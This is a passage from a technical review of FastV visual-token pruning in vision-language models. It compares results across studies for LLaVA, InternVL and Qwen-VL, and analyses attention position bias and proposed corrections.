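FastV lowers scores on POPE, MME and MMBench far less for InternVL3-8B than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B or LLaVA-1.5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses more than LLaVA-1.5 on MME and MMBench but less on POPE, so FastV's effect varies among newer models.

The last two rows look different because LLaVA-1.5 scores low on them even without pruning. It gets only 38.8 on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, which InternVL3-8B still beats with a ninth of its tokens. OCRBench, which is missing from the InternVL3 results, shows the same effect. FastV lowers Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 78.3 to 18.9 and LLaVA-1.5 from 30.2 to 16.8. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reads text much better than LLaVA-1.5 when both have all their tokens, but that advantage almost disappears when they keep only 11.1% of them.

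The LLaVA-1.5 baseline in this study is unusually weak. MME has a maximum of 2,800 points, so Qwen2.5-VL's score of 82.5 corresponds to 2,310, close to what other papers report. LLaVA-1.5's 48.1 corresponds to 1,347, well below the usual 1,862. The percentages for LLaVA-1.5 are therefore less certain than those for the other models.

### FastV against random pruning

A model can do badly under FastV because it needs most of its tokens or because FastV keeps the wrong ones. Random pruning helps separate the two, since it removes the same number of tokens without ranking them. The next table averages the relative scores on POPE, MME and MMBench, the three tests on which every model's score had room to fall. For InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, the random version also prunes at layer 2.

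| Kept fraction | Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | FastV | 94.0 | 96.6 | 90.9 |
| 33.3% | Random | 99.0 | 96.2 | 89.8 |
| 22.2% | FastV | 87.4 | 95.8 | 87.1 |
| 22.2% | Random | 95.7 | 93.6 | 86.3 |
| 11.1% | FastV | 67.7 | 93.0 | 69.4 |
| 11.1% | Random | 88.2 | 88.1 | 82.2 |

LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3-8B both keep about 88% of their scores when left with a random ninth of their visual tokens. The 25-point gap between them under FastV must therefore come mostly from how FastV ranks tokens, which helps InternVL3 and badly hurts LLaVA-1.5. InternVL3's small POPE loss doesn't prove that its tokens are more redundant.

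On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, FastV is slightly ahead of random pruning on these three tests down to 22.2% of visual tokens kept, then falls far behind. Over all ten tests, random pruning always leads, by 56.6 to 56.5 at 33.3%, 53.7 to 53.0 at 22.2% and 49.2 to 44.0 at 11.1%. Much of the difference comes from OCRBench, where FastV scores 36.4 and random pruning 45.6 at 22.2%.

On InternVL3-8B, by contrast, FastV beats random pruning at the two smaller token budgets. Over the model's nine tests, random pruning leads by 67.1 to 66.2 with 33.3% of visual tokens kept, but FastV leads by 65.0 to 63.9 at 22.2% and by 62.3 to 60.7 at 11.1%. The margins are small, and Peng and colleagues don't report the spread between random draws, so FastV's lead at 11.1% is weaker evidence than its 5.2-point deficit on Qwen2.5-VL.

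Only some of the trends that Peng and colleagues describe as consistent hold across all three families. Heavier pruning lowers performance more in every family, and at 11.1% FastV always scores below DivPrune, a method that selects tokens as different from one another as possible before the language model starts. But at 11.1% random pruning beats FastV by about five points on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and loses to it on InternVL3-8B, so the claim that random pruning is competitive everywhere obscures a difference between families.

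The claim that instruction following stays robust is also doubtful for FastV. On MIA-Bench, which tests how well a model follows detailed instructions about an image, keeping 11.1% of visual tokens with FastV lowers the score by 4.5% for InternVL3-8B, 17.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 38.1% for InternVL3-1B. LLaVA-1.5 was not tested on MIA-Bench.

### Smaller models and odd entries

FastV works well on InternVL3-8B but not on the 1B version. At 11.1% retention, it lowers the 1B model's MMBench score from 73.3 to 19.7. Random pruning after layer 2 does about as badly, scoring 17.1, but random pruning before the language model scores 58.7. On the 8B version, both kinds of random pruning score 72.0.

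The 1B model's problem therefore comes from where the pruning happens, regardless of which tokens are kept. The model may no longer answer in the required format, which would fit its poor score on MIA-Bench, or the pruning code may have a bug that affects this model. Peng and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that larger models tolerate pruning better. That may be true in general, but such a specific failure is weak evidence for it.

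Results on Qwen2.5-VL-3B resemble those on the 7B version. At 11.1% retention, FastV averages 43.8 and random pruning averages 50.6. Part of the gap comes from FastV's MME score, which drops from 68.2 at 22.2% retention to 20.6 at 11.1%. The results list the same 20.6 for GPrune, a quite different method, so a copying error is possible.

The results have other oddities. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 33.3%, GPrune and random pruning before the language model have six identical scores. The Math-Vision score falls from 24.3 to between 8 and 10 for every pruning method and fraction, which suggests that something besides the missing tokens changed. The two mathematics columns for InternVL3 appear to have been swapped. These problems do not affect the comparison on POPE, MME and MMBench, but they are another reason to prefer individual test scores to the published averages.

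The time savings are modest on the newer models too. With 11.1% of the visual tokens kept, InternVL3-8B finished MME in 497 seconds under FastV and 481 under random pruning, compared with 761 without pruning. FastV's ranking took only a third of a second over the whole run.

### LLaVA-NeXT compared with LLaVA-1.5

UniPruneBench does not include LLaVA-NeXT, the closest relative of LLaVA-1.5 that has a longer sequence. *LearnPrunerV2* (Takezoe, Bo and colleagues, 2026) lists FastV as a baseline on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The paper's own method trains small modules to decide which tokens to drop at each layer. The table averages FastV's relative scores on the five tests that all three models share: GQA, ScienceQA, TextVQA, MME and MMBench.

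| Kept fraction | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 576 tokens | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 2,880 tokens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1,280 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | 84.1 | 97.6 | 95.3 |
| 11.1% | 74.4 | 88.8 | 74.7 |

On five of the nine tests, LLaVA-NeXT keeps a much larger share of its scores than LLaVA-1.5, as one would expect if longer sequences are more redundant. It looks less robust on the other four. With 320 tokens, its POPE score falls from 86.3 to 49.5, its score on the Chinese version of MMBench from 60.5 to 42.5, and its MM-Vet score from 40.0 to 20.0. Over all nine tests, it keeps 94.4% of its performance with 640 tokens and 78.6% with 320, while LLaVA-1.5 keeps 83.0% and 72.7% with the same fractions of its tokens.

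The advantage nearly disappears when the models are compared at similar token counts instead of equal fractions. When FastV prunes LLaVA-NeXT to 640 tokens, the model beats unpruned LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576, on five of the nine tests and loses on four. At 320 tokens, it loses on all nine.

*Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also reports FastV scores on LLaVA-1.5. With 128 tokens, all seven scores on the shared tests match those of Takezoe and colleagues to the last digit. Both papers probably reused the results of one earlier run, so they do not count as two replications.

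That run also shows larger losses than the one in UniPruneBench. With 22.2% of the tokens kept, it loses 13% on ScienceQA and 31% on POPE, while UniPruneBench reports no loss on ScienceQA and 16% on POPE. If the LLaVA-NeXT scores came from a different implementation, some of the gap between the two models is not due to sequence length. But implementation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With 22.2% of the tokens, LLaVA-NeXT keeps 98% of its score on MME and 97% on MMBench, while LLaVA-1.5 keeps 87% and 91% even in UniPruneBench.

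### LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5

LLaVA-OneVision, also from 2024, extends LLaVA-NeXT's tiling to several images and to video. In *S²Prune*, Jia, Tang and Yang (2026) ran FastV on the 7B version with 729 visual tokens per image. On average over four tests, the model kept 82.4% of its performance with 160 tokens, 74.0% with 80 and 68.0% with 40. The loss varied widely by test, and with 40 tokens, MMMU fell only from 45.3 to 42.0, while OCRBench fell from 49.7 to 8.0.

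*EffiVLM-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, tested FastV on the same model and on Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-38B, using 15 single-image benchmarks. These are the relative scores on seven of them, first with 40% of the visual tokens kept and then with 10%.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 98 / 85 | 94 / 75 | 85 / 65 |
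| MMBench | 98 / 84 | 96 / 81 | 91 / 61 |
| GQA | 98 / 80 | 94 / 81 | 88 / 71 |
| TextVQA | 97 / 70 | 97 / 84 | 68 / 21 |
| DocVQA | 92 / 55 | 97 / 72 | 59 / 14 |
| ChartQA | 87 / 54 | 83 / 38 | 46 / 19 |
| OCRBench | 82 / 32 | 65 / 33 | 33 / 5 |

When FastV keeps 40% of the visual tokens, the first two models' scores drop only slightly on general questions and DocVQA. Scores on OCRBench and ChartQA already drop clearly. When it keeps 10%, every model scores worse on every text-rich benchmark.

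FastV now damages InternVL more than any other family, the reverse of the UniPruneBench result. On MMBench, InternVL2.5-38B keeps 61% of its score with a tenth of its tokens, while InternVL3-8B kept 93% with a ninth. On MME, the 38B model does worse with 40% of its tokens than the 8B model did with a ninth. Both models tile images the same way and put the thumbnail last, so layout alone cannot explain the difference.

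InternVL2.5-38B did not need all of its visual tokens, either. VisionZip, which selects tokens by the encoder's attention and merges many of the others, retained 90% of the MMBench score and 38% of the OCRBench score at the same 10% token budget. FastV must have kept less useful tokens or removed tokens at a bad point in the model.

These results are hard to compare with the others because Wang and colleagues define the kept fraction as an average over the language model's layers. Qwen2-VL-7B has 28 layers, so if FastV keeps all the visual tokens in the first two, those layers alone contribute 7.1 percentage points to the average. An average of 10% would then leave only about 3% of the tokens in the remaining 26 layers, which is a far harsher test than keeping 11.1% after layer 2.

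They may not have applied the definition this way, because they also report FastV at an average of 1%, which is impossible if even one of the 28 layers processes all the tokens. At that setting, they must have either pruned before the first layer or left the early layers out of the average.

The summary score in *EffiVLM-Bench* makes the losses look smaller than a plain average would. It is a root mean square of the relative scores, so benchmarks with high relative scores after pruning count for more than those with low ones. InternVL2.5-38B gets 0.58 at 10% by this measure, while the plain average of its 15 relative scores is 0.52.

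An advantage of this study over most others is that the input length varies with the benchmark. In samples of 100 questions per benchmark, the average input was 4,017 tokens for LLaVA-OneVision, 1,514 for InternVL2.5 and 762 for Qwen2-VL, text included. The number of tokens left after pruning does not predict which model performs best with FastV. At the same fraction, LLaVA-OneVision has about five times as many tokens left as Qwen2-VL, yet both have a summary score of 0.76 at 10%. InternVL2.5 has twice as many left as Qwen2-VL and does much worse.

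Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of token choice alone, using Qwen2-VL-7B on ChartQA. They identified the 10% of visual tokens that matter most by the encoder's measure. With 10% of all tokens kept, FastV scored 31.0. Preventing it from choosing any of those top tokens lowered the score only to 30.4, so it was hardly using them. Giving those tokens priority raised the score to 45.6. With 40% of all tokens kept, the same change raised the score from 67.4 to 70.0.

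The model, the number of tokens and the test were the same each time, so at least 14 points of the loss when 10% of the tokens were kept came from FastV's ranking. Even the improved selection scored far below the unpruned 81.6, and the remaining loss may be due to detail that is lost whichever 10% of the tokens are kept.

### Four different results for one model

Four of these studies use Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One of them, *CausalPrune* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lists FastV as a baseline for a method that estimates how much each token affects the output. The table shows FastV's relative scores with roughly a tenth of the tokens kept.

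| Study | Visual tokens before pruning | Kept | MME | MMBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 256 to 1,280 | 11.1% | 62.3 | 66.7 | – |
| Takezoe and colleagues | 1,280 | 11.1% | 67.6 | 67.1 | 75.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | 576 | 11.1% | 73.9 | 84.2 | 70.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,296 | 9.9% | 87.2 | 88.0 | 87.0 |

Across studies, FastV keeps anywhere from 67% to 88% of the same model's MMBench score. This 21-point spread is nearly as wide as the 27-point gap between the best and worst families in UniPruneBench. Sequence length can't explain the spread, because the second and fourth studies start with almost the same number of tokens but differ by about 20 points on both MME and MMBench.

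The differences probably come from the implementation. Papers differ on which attention scores FastV uses (see the first section), and they may also prune at different layers or calculate the fraction of kept tokens differently. Zheng and colleagues took the results for several baselines from the paper on CDPruner, an earlier method, so they may not have run FastV themselves.

FastV results on LLaVA-NeXT from one paper therefore can't be reliably compared with results on Qwen2.5-VL from another. Comparisons within a paper are more reliable, especially those between FastV and random pruning on the same model.

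### Long inputs of a fixed length

Three of the four studies in that table give every image the same number of tokens, although Qwen2.5-VL was designed to vary the number with image resolution. These three therefore test long sequences but not native dynamic resolution.

Takezoe and colleagues say they fix the input at 1,280 tokens to make the comparison fair. Jia and colleagues use a 24 by 24 grid, or 576 tokens, which at 28 by 28 pixels per token corresponds to a 672 by 672 pixel image. Zheng and colleagues start from 1,296 tokens, which would fit a 36 by 36 grid, but they present the results as evidence that their method generalizes to dynamic-resolution models.

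For LLaVA-NeXT, the usual figure of 2,880 tokens raises the same problem, because the model produces that many only when an image fills a whole canvas, such as 672 by 672 pixels. If the experiments gave every image a full square canvas, many of the tokens could be black padding that any method can safely drop. Otherwise, 2,880 is only the nominal maximum, and a budget of 320 keeps more than 11.1% of the tokens for many images.

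Fixing the input length can make pruning look easier because it enlarges small images, which adds tokens without adding information. In the samples of Wang and colleagues, Qwen2-VL used an average of 251 input tokens for an MMBench question, including the text. Qwen2.5-VL uses tokens of the same size, so its natural count should be similar, and an input of 1,280 tokens is about five times that. When Takezoe and colleagues prune to 284 tokens, the model still has more than it would normally start with. FastV's relative score of 94% on MMBench at that setting is therefore weak evidence of how many of the original tokens were redundant.

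Large images have the opposite problem. DocVQA inputs averaged 2,027 tokens on Qwen2-VL, so a limit of 1,280 would shrink the typical page and blur its small print before any pruning. This lowers the unpruned model's score, which makes the pruned model look better by comparison. The two studies of LLaVA-OneVision suggest how large this effect can be. With all its tokens, the model scores 49.7 on OCRBench in Jia and colleagues' fixed setup, where 729 tokens leave no room for tiles, and 59.5 in Wang and colleagues' setup. The evaluations may differ in other ways, but a ten-point loss before pruning is plausible. None of the three studies that fix Qwen2.5-VL's input includes DocVQA, where the model's ability to use more tokens should matter most.

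A varying token count can also change which method looks best, an effect that a test with fixed inputs would not show. Li and colleagues trained a small network to pick one token per object or part of an object. They tested this method, but not FastV, on Qwen2.5-VL and let the token count vary. Their method had the best average at all three heavier pruning settings on LLaVA-NeXT, but on Qwen2.5-VL with a third of the tokens kept, it scored 98.6% to a rival's 98.8%. They suspect that a pruner trained for fixed budgets does not suit images whose token count varies.

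UniPruneBench only partly avoids this flaw. It enlarges small images to meet a minimum of 256 tokens, and OCRBench questions averaged just 75 input tokens on Qwen2-VL in Wang and colleagues' samples. *EffiVLM-Bench* comes closest to normal use, but its definition of the kept fraction is the hardest to interpret.

### Possible reasons for the differences between families

The claim with the strongest evidence is that FastV's ranking suits some models better than others. The random baseline in UniPruneBench and the ChartQA experiment on Qwen2-VL both suggest this. None of these six studies has an experiment that settles why the ranking works on InternVL3-8B but fails on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The explanations below are untested.

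If attention favours late tokens, FastV would keep much of InternVL's thumbnail, which comes last. For an image with six tiles, the thumbnail makes up a seventh of the sequence, so all of the 11.1% of tokens kept could come from it. Those tokens would still cover every large object, which would fit the tiny loss on POPE, but would lose most small text, which would fit the 22.3% loss on SEED-Bench-2-Plus. LLaVA-NeXT, whose thumbnail comes first, loses 43% on POPE when the same fraction is kept. Qwen2.5-VL has no thumbnail. This is the most attractive explanation, but InternVL2.5-38B has the same layout as InternVL3 and did badly, though that might be because *EffiVLM-Bench* kept a smaller fraction of tokens.

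Position encoding could change which tokens receive attention in the second layer. Qwen2.5-VL uses row and column coordinates, while InternVL3 uses V2PE, which gives visual tokens smaller position steps. V2PE could explain any difference in results between InternVL3 and InternVL2.5, which lacks it, but the two models also differ in size and training.

Merging patches could contribute to the losses on text, but it cannot explain why InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which both merge patches, respond so differently to FastV. If merging made each lost token more harmful, both models should lose more than LLaVA-1.5. Under random pruning to 11.1% of tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B does lose more on the three general tests, but InternVL3-8B doesn't.

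Under FastV, InternVL3-8B loses less performance than InternVL3-1B, but InternVL2.5-38B loses more than either 7B model tested alongside it. Size alone therefore doesn't reliably predict the loss. How well a model could read text in images before pruning probably matters more, since LLaVA-1.5 had little of that ability to lose.

Researchers could easily check some of this by recording where FastV's surviving tokens lie in InternVL3-8B, then moving the thumbnail to the front of the sequence and running the test again. If the model's POPE score fell sharply, token order would be the likely cause, although the model might also do worse because it never saw that order in training. Running random pruning on the same rearranged input would show how much of the loss came from the unfamiliar order.

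## Why attention scores favour tokens by their position

FastV ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive from the last text token, usually after two or three layers. This score depends on both what a token shows and its distance from the question. On LLaVA-1.5, distance affects the score so strongly that FastV mostly keeps tokens from the bottom of the image, whatever the image contains.

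### How distance enters the score

The language model computes a raw score for each pair of tokens and converts these scores into attention weights. *ASAP* (2026) traces the bias to the raw score under ordinary RoPE. For a text token at position m and a visual token at position n, it is

s(m, n) = qᵀ R(m − n) k

where q is the text token's query vector, k is the visual token's key vector and R is RoPE's rotation.

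In Vicuna, each of these vectors has 128 numbers, which RoPE treats as 64 pairs, each rotating at its own speed θ. If the query and key match perfectly, the rotation multiplies each pair's contribution by a cosine. *Improving Visual Token Reduction via Rectifying Distortions for Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference* (2026) measures the decay by averaging these cosines at distance Δ:

D(Δ) = (1/64) · Σ cos(Δ · θⱼ)

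At distance zero, every cosine is 1. As the distance grows, the faster pairs rotate by increasingly different angles, and their cosines cancel out. With Vicuna's rotation speeds, the average cosine is about 0.5 at 40 positions, just over 0.2 at 600 and below 0.1 at 2,900. In LLaVA-1.5, the last visual token is often a few dozen positions from the end of the question, while the first is more than 600 away. Real queries and keys never match perfectly, so these figures only indicate a tendency.

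The decay matters most in the early layers. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that earlier tokens gain influence from layer to layer, counteracting the decay, because later tokens can attend to them but not the reverse. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a matching pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across 1,000 image-text pairs, attention favoured late tokens from the first layer, and this preference weakened after about the tenth. When only one quarter of the sequence was kept at a time, tokens from the middle of the image gave better answers in the early layers than those from the end, which had received the most attention.

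Selection then magnifies the bias because FastV keeps only the top-ranked tokens. In *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fitted one exponential curve to the attention that LLaVA-1.5 gives each position and another to how often FastV keeps the token there. On POPE, the fitted curves give the last visual token 2.6 times as much attention as the first, but a 15 times higher chance of being kept.

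### FastV applied window by window

Wen and colleagues found that, on 8,910 POPE samples, FastV kept tokens near the end of the sequence, at the bottom of the image, far more often than the rest. To test whether this caused FastV's loss of performance, they built Window FastV, which divides the image into windows and keeps a fixed number of top-scoring tokens from each. The table gives average relative scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight benchmarks.

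| Method | 144 tokens kept | 64 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random pruning | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Pooling neighbouring tokens | 96.4 | 87.6 |
| Window FastV | 93.2 | 87.2 |
| FastV | 89.8 | 78.2 |
| Reverse FastV (keeps the lowest scores) | 70.8 | 61.8 |

With 64 tokens, FastV trails random pruning by 10.9 points. Window FastV, which spreads the selection over the image by picking the highest-scoring tokens in each window, recovers 9.0 of those points. This is good evidence that position bias causes most of the gap. Most of the remaining 1.9 points come from the Chinese version of MMBench. Without that test, Window FastV averages 89.5 and random pruning 90.0. On these benchmarks, attention after layer 2 seems to add almost nothing once the selection covers the whole image.

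Reverse FastV does much worse than random pruning, which suggests that the scores contain some useful information. However, reversing the ranking also reverses the position bias, so part of the drop in performance may come from concentrating the kept tokens in a different part of the image.

### The collapse on RefCOCO

Pruning reduces accuracy far more when the task is to locate objects. Wen and colleagues kept 22.2% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens and tested it on eight splits of RefCOCO and two related datasets, where a predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one by more than half. Average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.8% with FastV, 20.2% with Window FastV and 23.2% with random pruning. The paper presents these averages as relative scores, but they are absolute accuracies. FastV's 18.8% is 32.5% of the unpruned model's accuracy.

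Wen and colleagues see a marked advantage for methods that cover the image evenly, but the evidence is weaker here than on the general benchmarks. All but two of the accuracies in the table match a whole number of correct answers out of 101, so each split probably had only about 100 questions, and the gap between FastV and Window FastV is small enough to be due to chance.

Random pruning also hurts localization, so position bias cannot be the only cause. *CAR* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies another likely cause in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Pruning removes visual tokens but keeps the text tokens, so the image receives a smaller share of the attention. With 9.9% of visual tokens kept, this share fell to 51–64% of its normal level in the middle layers, regardless of how the tokens were chosen. Adding log(N/k) to the raw attention scores of the remaining visual tokens, where N is the original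 number and k the number kept, raised the localization accuracy of existing methods by up to 24 points. The correction changes only how much attention these tokens receive, so token choice cannot explain the part of the loss that the correction recovers.

### The same method on LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL

FastV looks better in Wen and colleagues' results on newer models, but these results lack a random baseline. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, keeping 320 tokens with FastV lowered the POPE score from 86.5 to 78.3, or 91% of the unpruned score, compared with 68% for LLaVA-1.5 when the same fraction of tokens was kept. Takezoe and colleagues reported a score of 49.5 for the same model, test and token budget, so it is unclear how robust LLaVA-NeXT is to pruning with FastV.

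With FastV, Qwen2-VL-7B kept an average of 94.0% of its unpruned performance with 33.3% of the visual tokens, 91.0% with 22.2%, and 84.0% with 11.1%. On the seven tests it shares with LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL kept about 84% of its performance with 11.1% of the tokens, while LLaVA-1.5 kept about 75%. On TextVQA, however, Qwen2-VL kept only 73%, compared with 82% for LLaVA-1.5.

In a second set of results, Qwen2-VL keeps at least 99.6% of its original performance in all three settings. Here Wen and colleagues count the merging of four patches into one token as part of the reduction. Merging alone removes 75% of the patches, so a 66.7% reduction requires no pruning, and an 88.9% reduction should leave about 44% of the visual tokens. These results show that Qwen2-VL tolerates light pruning, but not that FastV works when only 11.1% of the visual tokens are kept.

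### Three changes to FastV

Endo and colleagues studied this positional bias in a model that combines Llama 2 7B with SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP. When FastV kept a quarter of the tokens after layer 3, the kept tokens were on average 80.7% of the way down the image. An unbiased selection would average 50%, and keeping exactly the bottom quarter would give 87.5%.

They then tried computing the ranking score without RoPE, pruning after layer 8 instead of layer 3, and adding tokens from an evenly spaced grid. The localization column averages results on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg and OCID-Ref, a robotics test with cluttered scenes.

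| Selection | Localization, layer 3 | Localization, layer 8 | TextVQA, layer 3 | TextVQA, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV's score | 5.9 | 23.3 | 31.8 | 45.0 |
| Score without RoPE | 16.7 | 27.3 | 41.6 | 49.0 |
| Evenly spaced tokens only | 28.0 | 30.3 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| Score without RoPE, plus evenly spaced tokens | 27.2 | 35.6 | 46.6 | 51.7 |
| No pruning | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 |

Removing RoPE from the score nearly triples localization accuracy at layer 3, but keeping an evenly spaced grid of tokens, regardless of the image or question, works much better. At layer 8, removing RoPE helps less because the position bias is already weaker.

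Pruning at a later layer also improves the selection of tokens. Endo and colleagues took the tokens chosen by the RoPE-free score at each layer and ran the model again with only those tokens from the start. RefCOCO accuracy was 16.3 with the tokens chosen at layer 3 and 29.8 with those chosen at layer 8. However, pruning later reduces the saving in computation from 68% to 56% for the attention-based versions, and from 61% to 50% when they add the grid.

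Their full method, FEATHER, combines all three changes and prunes again after layer 16. It reaches 39.3 on localization while saving 64% of the computation. The model's own attention uses RoPE throughout. When Endo and colleagues shuffled the position numbers of the visual tokens in the unpruned model, localization fell from 53.2 to 8.0, while GQA fell only from 63.3 to 60.3.

### Whether position encoding is the whole cause

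Endo and colleagues attribute the position bias to RoPE's decay, but when Zhao and colleagues removed RoPE from FastV's score on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average over ten benchmarks fell from 59.6 to 58.4 with 128 tokens. TextVQA and POPE improved, as they did for Endo and colleagues, but GQA and both versions of MMBench got worse. Dividing the attention scores by a smooth curve fitted to the position bias raised the average to 61.7. Zhao and colleagues argue that language models also learn to favour recent tokens from their training text, so changing the position encoding cannot remove the whole bias.

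They found that padding is a second source of this bias. LLaVA-1.5 pads images to a square, and the padded areas receive high attention scores even though they show nothing. On three benchmarks, correcting for position raised FastV's average from 62.0 to 64.0, excluding padding raised it to 64.2, and doing both raised it to 64.6. The two corrections overlap heavily, probably because wide photographs have a band of padding at the bottom. Padding should mostly stop being a problem in the newer models, since LLaVA-NeXT removes padding rows and columns before the language model, and InternVL and Qwen resize images without padding them.

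The bias may sometimes favour the beginning of the sequence as well as the end. *Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs* (2025) found that FastV favoured tokens at both. Even with the bias removed, early attention may be a poor guide to which tokens matter. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues gave all visual tokens the same position when computing the score. This improved FastV's results on every benchmark they tried, but it still did worse than random pruning on some, including POPE. *DIPrune* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that about 47% of the tokens with the highest attention in the final layer scored low in the early layers.

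### D²Pruner's correction

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *D²Pruner*, estimate the bias separately for each model. They run 1,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, through the model with a generic request for a description, and average the attention at each position. They then divide the attention for a new image by this average:

corrected score = attention for this image / (average attention at this position + ε)

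where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A token ranks highly if it gets more attention than its position usually does. D²Pruner then selects high-scoring tokens while skipping those that are too similar to ones it has already chosen, or, for localization, too close to them as well. It prunes after layer 2 in the tests below, which list average relative scores.

| Model and tests | Kept | FastV | DivPrune | D²Pruner |
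|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, nine general tests | 11.1% | 86.4 | – | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seven tests | 10% | 67.1 | 74.0 | 81.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, seven general tests | 10% | 88.3 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, RefCOCO and sister sets | 10% | 34.5 | 40.7 | 85.7 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where InternVL2.5 localizes fairly accurately with a tenth of its tokens. This result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from correcting the bias. In an ablation on LLaVA-1.5, the correction alone beat FastV on localization, and adding the rule against similar tokens improved localization further. DivPrune, which uses no attention scores, also beats FastV in all three rows where both appear.

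The correction may not work equally well everywhere. An average over photographs reflects where people tend to place objects as well as the model's bias, so it may not suit documents. RefCOCO is a favourable test because it also consists of COCO photographs. On LLaVA-1.5, Zhao and colleagues found that dividing by a raw average raised FastV's score only from 59.6 to 59.8, far less than dividing by their smooth curve did.

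### What "late" means in a tiled sequence

Token order matters more when a model tiles its images. The last tokens come from the bottom rows of the full image in LLaVA-NeXT and from the thumbnail in InternVL.

The example page from earlier shows how different the results could be. Suppose, as an extreme case, that FastV kept exactly the last 11.1% of the sequence:

- LLaVA-NeXT would keep 238 of its 2,144 tokens. These would cover just under five of the map's 32 rows, or about 15% of the page, and the whole thumbnail would be gone.
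- InternVL would keep 199 of its 1,792 tokens, all from the thumbnail. They would cover the lower three quarters of the page, but at a resolution too low for most small text.

LLaVA-NeXT would completely lose the line of text near the top of the page. InternVL would keep it only in the thumbnail, where it would probably be illegible.

This is inferred from the token order, not measured, and one benchmark score for InternVL2.5-8B fits it poorly. When FastV kept 10% of the tokens, the model scored 85.1 on POPE but only 32.0 on RefCOCO's validation split. LLaVA-1.5 scores 69.3 on that split with a single low-resolution view, so a complete thumbnail should have let InternVL score higher than 32.0. Either FastV kept only parts of the thumbnail, or the reduced share of attention made the remaining tokens hard to use.

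Among the tiles, the bias should follow tile order rather than height on the page. On the example page, the bottom row of InternVL's top-left tile comes 257 or more positions before the top row of the top-right tile. FastV would therefore favour the top of the top-right tile over the bottom of the top-left one. *ShaRP* (2025) describes a similar effect in video, where attention favoured later frames even when the question was about the middle of the clip.

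A preference for the bottom of the image could be especially harmful for LLaVA-NeXT. Liu and colleagues found that the upper regions tend to hold more meaningful content, judging by the encoder's attention. Dropping the most important tile instead of the least important one lowered performance by an average of 2.4% across benchmarks and by 5.5% on MM-Vet.

InternVL3's smaller position steps should weaken the decay. If each visual token advanced the position by 0.25, the page's 1,792 tokens would span only 448 positions. Less biased attention scores may be another reason why FastV beat random pruning on InternVL3-8B in UniPruneBench.

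D²Pruner's correction may also be misaligned on tiled images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe the visual tokens as a single grid and stretch the average to fit when the number of tokens changes. But the thumbnail makes up a thirteenth of an InternVL sequence with 12 tiles and a seventh of one with six. Stretching the average from 12 tiles to fit six would therefore apply tile values to almost half the thumbnail, unless the code handles the thumbnail and tiles separately.

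### Rows and columns in Qwen

With M-RoPE, distance has three parts. *Where and How to Prune* (2026) derives that attention depends on the differences in time, row and column, and the decay measure becomes a weighted sum of one term for each:

D = w_t · D_t(Δt) + w_h · D_h(Δh) + w_w · D_w(Δw)

For a still image, the time difference is the same for every visual token, so it cannot affect their ranking. For the example page and a 20-token question, the last text token is 36 to 67 positions from the image's rows and 20 to 67 from its columns. In LLaVA-NeXT, the distances for the same question range from 20 to 2,163.

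Position bias from the encoding should therefore be much weaker in Qwen and favour the bottom-right corner. However, the available measurement, which the 2025 preprint of *D²Pruner* reports, shows that averaged attention in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL favours the edges of the image. The preprint attributes this to relative position encoding and LLaVA's bottom bias to absolute encoding. That explanation fails because LLaVA's language model also uses RoPE, a relative encoding. The 2026 version omits both the comparison and the explanation.

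A weak decay doesn't guarantee a good ranking, since FastV does worse than random pruning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B when 11.1% of visual tokens are kept. In Qwen2-VL, the row and column terms may also decay at different rates because each has its own group of rotation speeds. Qwen3-VL mixes the speeds among the time, row and column terms, according to *RIG-RoPE* (2026), so its bias could differ again.

### When the question names what to look for

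Pruning by attention from the text has one advantage over random pruning because it can favour tokens relevant to the question. Wen and colleagues tested this with Visual Haystack, where the model must use one named object to find the right image in a set and then answer whether another object is in it. They kept 22.2% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens. The columns show the number of images, and guessing would give about 50%.

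| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 86.5 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 58.3 | 53.5 |
| FastV | 76.3 | 61.2 | 58.3 | 53.4 | 52.1 |
| Random pruning | 75.2 | 62.1 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 50.8 |

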